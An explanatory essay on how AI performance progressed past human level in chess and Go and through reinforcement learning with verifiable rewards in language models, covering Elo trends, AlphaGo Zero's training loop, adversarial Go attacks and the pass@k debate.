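### Progress before and after passing the best humans

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the human range to 1957, when the first complete chess program played at about a beginner's level, a rating of 800. It dates the end to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the SSDF list. Kasparov had the highest human rating at the time, 2851, and the human record is 2882. By these dates, chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. AI Impacts' summary gives about 11 years for the progress from there to the best level at the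 time of writing, but its own dates for that period, 2006 and 2020, are 14 years apart.

The comparison uses 2006 instead of 1997 because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue had a higher rating than the world champion. Deep Blue was also a supercomputer, while the SSDF tests programs on ordinary computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that programs on ordinary computers passed the champion's rating in 2005, with the engine Shredder 9.

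The table shows how fast the best rating rose in each period. The 1957 rating comes from a graph whose source AI Impacts could not find. The other ratings come from the SSDF. The 2020 rating is from Sandin and Haworth (2020), *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*, and the last rating is from *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

| Period | Best rating at start and end | Elo gained per year |
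|---|---|---|
| 1957–2006 | 800 to 2902 | 43 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3558 to 3610 | 18 |

Progress was about a fifth slower from 2006 to 2020, after engines passed the best humans, than from 1984 to 2006. Data from before 1984 are less reliable. But over half of the gain after 2006 came in just over two years, when the top rating jumped to 3238. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes that jump partly to a new version of Rybka and partly to faster test computers, which the SSDF introduced at about the same time. From 2008 to 2020 the best rating rose by only 27 points a year.

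That would be a large change in the rate of improvement if ratings from different years were comparable, but they have drifted. Rybka 3 was rated 3238 in 2008, while its successor, Rybka 4, was rated only 3198 on the 2020 list, on the same kind of computer. Counting from Rybka 4, which came out in 2010, the best rating rose by 36 points a year. Drift also affects the figure for 2020 to 2023. On the 2023 list, Stockfish 12 was rated about 3549, slightly below Stockfish 11's rating in 2020, although it had beaten Stockfish 11 easily in direct matches.

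AI Impacts assumed a linear trend from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. It was looking for sudden jumps, so this result doesn't rule out a gradual slowdown.

Other measurements show progress continuing at quite different speeds. According to its release notes, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than the leading 2016 version, a gain of about 80 points a year. On Pohl's list, Stockfish rose from 3811 for the June 2023 version to 3905 for the September 2026 version, about 30 points a year. Gains also come in bursts. In December 2025, Pohl wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) that he feared progress would soon stall again. Within a year, the best test version was 45 points above the January 2026 release.

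### How much came from faster computers?

Running a modern engine on an old computer helps separate software gains from hardware gains. *Measuring hardware overhang* simulated this by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, and estimated that the engine would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used better data on old processors and revised the date to 1997. Engines of the time did not reach that level on ordinary PCs until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

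The opposite test gives an old engine more computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. In those eight years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from an eightfold increase in computation, but it needed about a 32-fold increase to match Stockfish 13.

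The total gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that includes many engines. It was 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests of its versions against each other, which exaggerate differences. Hardware therefore explains 30 to 50% of the progress and software the rest. Counting doublings gives a similar split, since hardware's eightfold gain is three doublings and software's 32-fold gain is five. All the games were very fast, and the split could differ in slower ones.

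The follow-up study also measured how much Stockfish 8 gained from each doubling of computation. The study started with the engine at a strong level and repeatedly halved the number of positions it could search per move. The table averages the results over groups of four doublings.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
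| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

Stockfish 8's gain from doubling computation shrank over the whole range, from 335 points for the first doubling to 14 for the last. The decline began far below Kasparov's level and continued far above it, and the steps are too noisy to show whether anything changed near 2850. The exact numbers depend on the engine, and Houdini 3 kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about four times as much computation as Stockfish 8 did.

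If computers get faster at a steady rate, a curve like this makes ratings rise more slowly over time unless software improves enough to compensate. The SSDF's results fit this pattern. When it moved to faster computers in 2008, the average program gained about 120 points. Ten engines on the 2020 list were rated on both those computers and the next generation, and gained only 39 points on average. The second upgrade increased speed by less, which explains part of the difference.

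People have mistaken diminishing returns for a plateau before. One commenter on the study pointed out that Ken Thompson, who built the champion chess machine Belle, described the gains from deeper search as flattening out in the 1980s, when machines were still well below the world champion.

### Replacing the hand-written formula

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation function. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that this efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) learned from the scores an engine gave to millions of positions after searching to moderate depth. It could therefore detect, without searching, some of what the engine had previously needed a search to find. A typical move changes only a few pieces, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can still search quickly on an ordinary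 processor.

The developers tested the new evaluation against the old one in 60,000 fast games. The new one won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a gain of 92.8 Elo. Doggers put the whole gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 Elo in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, slightly more than Kaufman's 116. At the SSDF's average rate for 2006 to 2020, a gain that large would have taken at least two and a half years.

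The hand-written formula was the main human contribution to how Stockfish evaluated positions, and version 16.1 removed it entirely in 2024. Developers trained later networks on scores from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. They replaced human knowledge with machine knowledge long after engines had passed the best players, and progress sped up for a while.

### How draws and rating lists distort the curve

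As chess programs approach perfect play, their ratings reflect improvement less well. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough, so even a perfect player could not keep winning against a very strong one. He puts the ceiling at about 4000. That number means little unless it refers to a particular rating list, since one engine already has 4101 on one of the lists Banks reports. The argument for a ceiling is still sound if chess is a draw, though nobody has proved that it is.

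Suppose an engine loses 20% of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player scores 60%, which puts it 70 rating points ahead. If the engine improves until it loses only 10%, it gains about 36 points. Halving its losses again, to 5%, adds only 17. Each halving might be just as hard, but it adds about half as many points as the one before.

Stockfish's own tests of NNUE show a milder version of this. In fast games, where each engine had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, NNUE won 2.8 games for every loss, and 45% of games were draws. The developers then played 40,000 more games with twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one. Draws rose to 61% and NNUE won 4.8 games for every loss, but its measured gain fell slightly, to 89.5 Elo.

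Testers try to reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side. Even so, 63% of the 39,000 games Stockfish 19 has played for Pohl's list were drawn, and Black won only 41 games. At this level, a large starting advantage is usually not enough to win.

Progress can also be measured by how much computing time an engine needs to find equally good moves, a measure that draws don't compress. Stockfish's developers estimate that Stockfish 17, from 2024, can analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14, from 2021, at about the same quality. That is a gain of about 1.8 times a year, compared with 1.5 times a year between 2013 and 2021, when the total gain was 32-fold. By this measure, software progress did not slow down. The comparison is rough and favours recent versions, because when extra search adds little strength, even a small improvement saves a lot of computing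 time.

Differences between rating lists can also create a false bend in a graph. The SSDF gives each player two hours for the first 40 moves, while the testing group CCRL allows two minutes plus one second per move on its fastest main list. In mid-2026 Stockfish was rated 3792 on that list (CCRL, 2026) but 3653 on the group's slower one (Wikipedia, *Stockfish (chess)*). A graph that switched from the faster list to the slower one would show a drop of 139 points even if the engine had not changed.

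The SSDF's newest standard processor was also the same in 2023 as in 2020, so most engines on its list no longer gained from faster computers as they had in earlier decades. Volunteers run most of these lists, and Werner (2026), in *CEGT*, reports that another group no longer updates two of its lists because nobody is available to run them.

Effort on the engines has grown in at least one respect, the amount of training data. The first NNUE networks learned from millions of positions, and those in Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions. Volunteers also lend the Stockfish project their computers for testing. Recent gains have therefore probably required more computation per Elo point than earlier ones, though draws would raise that figure even if the engines were improving steadily.

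### What chess can and can't say about human data

Chess engines' ratings probably rose more slowly after 2006 than before, by a fifth to a half according to the SSDF's figures. But returns to computation were already diminishing well below the human level, and draws and unchanged test computers account for much of the later slowing. The data show no sign that the human level itself was a barrier, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a task need not become sharply harder just above human ability. However, chess programs took about half a century to cross the human range, so their history doesn't support the expectation that AI would cross it quickly.

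Chess is much weaker evidence about what happens when a system runs out of human examples to copy, because chess engines had never depended on them. The switch from formulas written by humans to neural networks was also unusually easy, because developers could get better training data by letting an existing engine search further. In most other work, no program can reliably improve on human judgement just by computing for longer. Go is a closer comparison, because the first program to beat a Go champion started by imitating human games.

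## What did Go show about learning from human games?

Go programs got part of the way to champion strength by learning from human games, and they got far beyond it through self-play, or learning by playing against copies of themselves. DeepMind's programs kept improving quickly for at least ten months after one of them beat a leading professional.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Programmers had also failed to write a good formula for judging positions, so the methods that beat Kasparov at chess did not work for Go.

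### From human games to the first AlphaGo

DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of the result of each. First, a neural network learned to predict people's moves by training on 30 million positions from games on an online server. It predicted the move the person played 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

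Next, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one amateur rank. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi, though they were also worse at predicting those moves.

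AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on complete human games failed because positions from the same game are too alike to count as separate examples, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. Its error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so it had learned to generalise. Self-play could supply as many separate games as the training required.

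The finished program combined these networks with a search through possible moves. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

Human games were still useful at this point. The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

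### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the training method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes a position and outputs a probability *p*(*a*) for each move *a* and a value *v*, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps.

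1. **Search.** The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. At each point, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average value found after that move so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried.
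2. **Play.** The search turns its visit counts into new probabilities π(a). Early in a game, π(a) is simply the share of visits that went to *a*. The program picks a move from these probabilities and repeats the search for the other side.
3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result *z* is 1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
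4. **Train.** The network's weights change to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the second makes its move probabilities more like those of the search.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B only 10%. The search starts with A but finds a strong reply to it, and uses 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B from 10% towards 62.5%, which is B's share of the simulations. The next search that reaches a similar position will try B early and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

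The second term is the same cross-entropy used to pre-train language models, except that the target comes from the program's own search instead of a human author. The target therefore improves whenever the network does. This is a form of expert iteration, in which a system finds better answers by search or repeated attempts and then learns to produce them directly. Developers have adapted the idea to language models.

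The loop works as long as the search finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. In AlphaGo Zero, it found much better ones. At the end of training, the network had a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui.

### The same network with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero differed from earlier versions in many ways, so its wins against them would not show that self-play was better than human data. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games, and used it with search in the same way.

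The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player, AlphaGo Zero, overtook it within 24 hours of training. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was also stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol.

The self-play networks played better than the human-trained network but were worse at predicting human moves, as one would expect if good play eventually requires moves that people don't make. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger one after 40 days. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, then came to favor variations that professionals had not known. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only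 late in training.

The paper is inconsistent about which network was better at predicting the winners of professional games. According to its text, the human-trained network was better, but its table shows smaller errors for self-play (0.177 and 0.180) than for human training (0.207).

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, which had a rating of 3,739, by 100 games to 0. The paper shows AlphaGo Zero's rating at that point only on a graph, but the match gives a rough lower bound. A player with a true winning rate of 97% would win 100 games in a row only about 5% of the time, so AlphaGo Zero's rate was probably higher than that. A 97% rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points over AlphaGo Lee, which would put AlphaGo Zero at roughly 4,300 or higher. A second version, with a larger network and 40 days of training, reached 5,185.

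The longer run used six times as many games but probably added less than 900 points, so returns to training were diminishing well above the human level. Running out of human examples can't explain this, because AlphaGo Zero was trained without any.

According to the paper, pure reinforcement learning takes "just a few more hours to train" than learning from human data. That is true of elapsed time but misleading about the amount of computation. The three-day run played 4.9 million games. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, this took over a trillion evaluations by the network. The training updates processed only about 1.4 billion positions. By this estimate, AlphaGo Zero used roughly 800 evaluations for each position processed in training, whereas the human-trained network needed none to generate its examples because they came from existing human games.

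### Did progress slow once programs had passed people?

AI Impacts estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had reached by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The page lists three more years to the best performance at the time of writing, but that is only the time that had passed since 2017. It doesn't include a measure of how much programs improved in those years, so we can't tell from it whether progress slowed down.

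DeepMind's own ratings are more informative because all four versions in the table played in the same tournament or had ratings tied to it. The dates are those of the programs' best-known matches, except for AlphaGo Zero's, which is its publication date.

| Version | Date | Rating | Points gained per month since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
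| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 |

AlphaGo improved almost as fast in the ten months after its match with Lee Sedol as in the five months before it. Progress was slower after those ten months, though AlphaGo Zero had probably finished training some time before DeepMind published its results. The later versions also needed less hardware: AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's AI chips, while Master and Zero ran on four each.

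AlphaGo Master is the version of AlphaGo most relevant to the slowdown argument. Like a modern language model, it learned first from human examples and then from reinforcement learning. Its reinforcement learning algorithm was almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so switching from imitation to self-play caused no visible slowdown at human level. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-written features, so the loss doesn't show that learning from human games held it back.

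Much of the improvement came from better network designs. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same set of self-play games, one change added over 600 Elo points and another added about 600 more. Human researchers found both changes, and another team might have taken longer to find them.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, showed that self-play training could take much less computation. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, after 1.4 GPU-years of computation, spread over about 27 GPUs. ELF had used 74 GPU-years, about 50 times as much. In one match, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, which corresponds to a lead of about 69 Elo points.

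Wu removed KataGo's techniques one at a time to measure how much each one helped. The most useful was training the network to predict who would own each point on the board and what the final score would be. A win or loss alone gives the network almost no information about where it went wrong, but a wrong prediction about one corner shows which part of the board it misjudged. Removing these predictions made training take 1.65 times as long. Together, the six techniques Wu tested made training about nine times faster, with Go-specific features and shortcuts contributing a factor of 1.55. Like the falling cost of matching existing language models, the 50-fold saving is for reaching a level that another program had already reached.

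KataGo has kept improving since then, but it is hard to say how fast. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that by the time of its experiments, KataGo had trained for about 30 times as long as in Wu's original run and was stronger. According to KataGo's training history, its public run, which began in 2020, had improved "a bit" on the previous peak by 2024. In August 2026 the project switched to the design used in language models, the Transformer, which its developers found stronger and more efficient.

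KataGo's website shows the ratings only on a graph, which favours large, slow networks because it compares networks that search equal numbers of positions. According to the site, doubling the program's speed still adds an estimated 150 to 250 points, far more than Stockfish 8 gained from its last doublings in chess. Go games normally can't end in a draw, so ratings have more room to rise. Volunteers supply the computation and recently produced about 400,000 games a week, not much above the average since 2020. A slower rise in KataGo's strength would therefore be partly due to computation that has hardly grown.

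### How far ahead are the programs?

A handicap match in July 2026 gives some idea of how far programs are ahead of people. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts the advantage at about 17 points of territory. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

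The result suggests that Elo ratings exaggerate the lead, although three games can't measure the gap precisely and KataGo would presumably have played better with more time. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. At 230 points per amateur rank, the figure in DeepMind's first paper, that is more than six ranks. Amateurs normally even out each rank with one handicap stone, but two were enough for Shin. This is probably partly because one stone decides more games between very strong players, who waste fewer points. Professionals have also had ten years to learn from the programs. Ratings based on games between programs can be inflated too, which is why Silver and colleagues included games against people in their calculations.

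### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Self-play also left weaknesses that ordinary opponents rarely exposed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Human amateurs could easily beat this new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

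The attacking program's most successful strategy gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked program online, without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs it hadn't targeted.

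KataGo's developers added examples of such positions to its training, which helped against the known attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

These defeats suggest that there is no single level of ability that a system passes once and for all. KataGo had played millions of games, but all against versions of itself, and nothing in those games encouraged building such rings. A system that learns from experience can become far better than people in the situations it practises and still be worse than an amateur in others. Shin seems to have won in a different way. He chose an opening that settled much of the board early, avoided fights and protected his lead.

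### Why the loss of human examples mattered so little

Go has exact rules, so a program can work out the position after any sequence of moves without trying it in the real world. This lets the search improve on the network. Every game also has a clear winner, which gives the program the objective score that Ord pointed to. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, without paying opponents or causing harm when it lost.

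Few kinds of work have all three features. Mathematics and programming come fairly close when a computer can check the answer, but a business strategy or a piece of legal advice doesn't end in a clear win or loss. Go shows that human level is not a natural limit on learning and that a developer can switch from imitation to experience without a change in the rate of improvement, though the same switch may not be as easy in other fields.

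Go supports more of the slowdown argument than its outcome suggests. The network that only imitated people fell behind, and finding better examples took hundreds of times as much computation as using existing ones. Progress continued because DeepMind had that computation and could use it quickly. If each game had taken a month and cost a thousand dollars, the same algorithm would have needed centuries to play its first few thousand games, unless DeepMind could have paid to run many at once.

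## How does training on checked answers get past human examples?

If a program can check answers, a model can learn from its own attempts. The model tries a problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't need human solutions, so human skill sets no obvious limit on what it can learn. But it has to succeed occasionally, and finding those successes takes far more computation than copying a solution someone has already written.

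The score from such a check is a verifiable reward. Besides correct final answers, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists passed software tests, valid proofs, satisfied constraints and simulator scores as sources of this reward.

### Sixteen attempts at one problem

One question on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, is about a town of 900 people. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. There are 437 people who own exactly two of these things and 234 who own exactly three. The question is how many own all four, and the answer is 73.

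Suppose a model in training writes 16 solutions, and four of them end with 73. A program gives those four a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A cap on the size of each change keeps one batch from altering the model too much.

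If only one of the 16 solutions had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87 and each of the others would have had −0.26, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 are wrong or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The program checks only the final number. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution to this problem by a Qwen model that had received no reinforcement learning. The model first gets a negative number of residents, rejects that result and starts again. It then adds the four groups of owners up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and the overlaps to 805 instead of 905, and it arrives at 73 only because these two errors cancel out. GRPO would reinforce this solution, including its errors. Errors seldom cancel out, so over many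 problems the training should still favour sound reasoning.

### Imitating one's own successes

Expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, is a simpler way to use the same attempts. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the developer trains it on the solutions that reach the right answer. The improved model then tries the problems again. When the model fails a problem, the developer gives it the right answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads there, so it gets training examples even for problems it can't yet solve. ReST, a successor from 2023, generates a large batch of outputs and trains on them several times, keeping only the better-scoring ones each time.

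In the example above, expert iteration would train on the four correct solutions and throw away the other twelve. GRPO also trains on the wrong ones, and it collects new attempts after every few updates, so the model learns from its current mistakes.

Developers often combine the two methods. A case study of DeepSeek's R1 in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the company followed a round of reinforcement learning with ordinary training on about 600,000 reasoning samples that had passed a filter. R1 then went through a second round of reinforcement learning.

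### Reasoning without human demonstrations

R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, is the best-documented test of whether a language model needs human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and based the reward only on whether the answer was right and in the required format.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. It also did better than 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of this. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

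To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 from the same starting model but first had it imitate a few thousand readable, conversational solutions. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 at different stages. All figures are percentages from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after imitating examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
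| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The examples made R1 much better at following instructions and somewhat better at programming. In mathematics they gave it almost no lasting advantage over R1-Zero, and in science R1-Zero stayed ahead. For these two subjects, at least, DeepSeek could leave out human demonstrations at this stage without losing much.

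Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, R1-Zero started from a model pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits this data with letting the model produce plausible candidate solutions for selection during reinforcement learning.

Other groups soon repeated the experiment with different models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports large gains in accuracy across a range of them, and *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) extends the method to general reasoning and open-ended tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used over ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

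### New ability or better odds?

A higher score after training could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *s* per attempt, then

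pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Researchers collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* would include a correct one.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with nine or more attempts per problem, the original model solves more problems on average, and with 256 it almost certainly solves both.

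Yue and colleagues found crossing curves like these in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows results for one model with 7 billion weights on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

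Another 7-billion-weight model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all among the original 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't give a model new ways of reasoning. They suggest that a language model has too many possible sentences to explore at random, so it needs pre-training to guide it towards sensible attempts. But pre-training also keeps the model close to its existing behaviour, because attempts that differ greatly from it are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

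Lucky guesses could explain part of the original models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of 25 difficult school-level problems that an original model had solved, 24 had at least one valid solution. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. So guessing doesn't account for the result, though the owners' problem above shows that even a solution that looks valid may not be.

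After 450 training steps, the model in the table solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, while the original model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Training that only made rare successes reliable could in principle more than double that 28%, without the model learning to solve anything new.

### Longer training and harder problems

A group at NVIDIA replied that most experiments had stopped too soon. Its ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on a mixture of tasks and reported that the model learned to solve problems the original could not. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued the project and found that progress had nearly stopped after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of the same training raised the mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. Increasing the attempts per problem from 16 to 512 instead raised it slightly more, to 63.0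 after 174 hours.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then tested the ProRL models with thousands of attempts per question. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote the paper. A later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but it no longer solved 175 that the original did. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. Both it and the original solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts, so the training may not have added a new skill there. On a few other types of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed.

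*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result varies by task. The researchers trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems than the original. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original rarely got right, the share solved in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, although the training had included no such tasks.

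Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer approaches per question than the original, but 12.7% of its solutions used an approach found in none of the original's 16 solutions to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the original's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a much faster binary search. This is weak evidence that the trained model invented new approaches, because an approach the original used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions in 44% of cases. They also prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that training can increase or reduce the number of problems solved just by changing how often a system uses approaches it already has.

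The clearest expansion in the range of problems models could solve came from adding outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher, then trained them on problems near the limit of their ability. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is partly catch-up progress because some of the new skill came from the teacher, and a developer at the frontier would have no stronger teacher to use.

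Small models given modest amounts of training seem to improve mostly by becoming more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. These models all had at most 32 billion weights, while the leading companies' models are much larger and receive far more reinforcement learning. The larger models' new mathematical results, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, don't show how much of their ability came from this kind of training.

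### One success in a million

Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started on problems that a model almost never solves, which developers call the cold-start problem. GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails, and the table shows how often that happens.

| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups, 16 attempts each | Useful groups, 512 attempts each |
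|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.05% |

If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, it would need about 62,500 groups of 16 attempts to get one group with a success. R1-Zero's training run had about 333,000 groups, so if every problem had been that hard, the model would have learned from only about five of them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shortage of rewards is worst when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Wu and colleagues also doubt that this training could turn GPT-2 into an advanced reasoner.

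Odds this low arise easily in problems with many steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. If it first practises on problems with three such steps, it solves one in eight, so 88% of groups contain a success. If that practice raises its success on each step from 50% to 90%, it will solve the 20-step problem in 12% of attempts. This counts as a new ability under pass@256, even though training only made familiar steps more reliable. The dispute over pass@k therefore matters less than it seems to when work consists of many familiar steps, and more when a solution needs a step that the model never tries.

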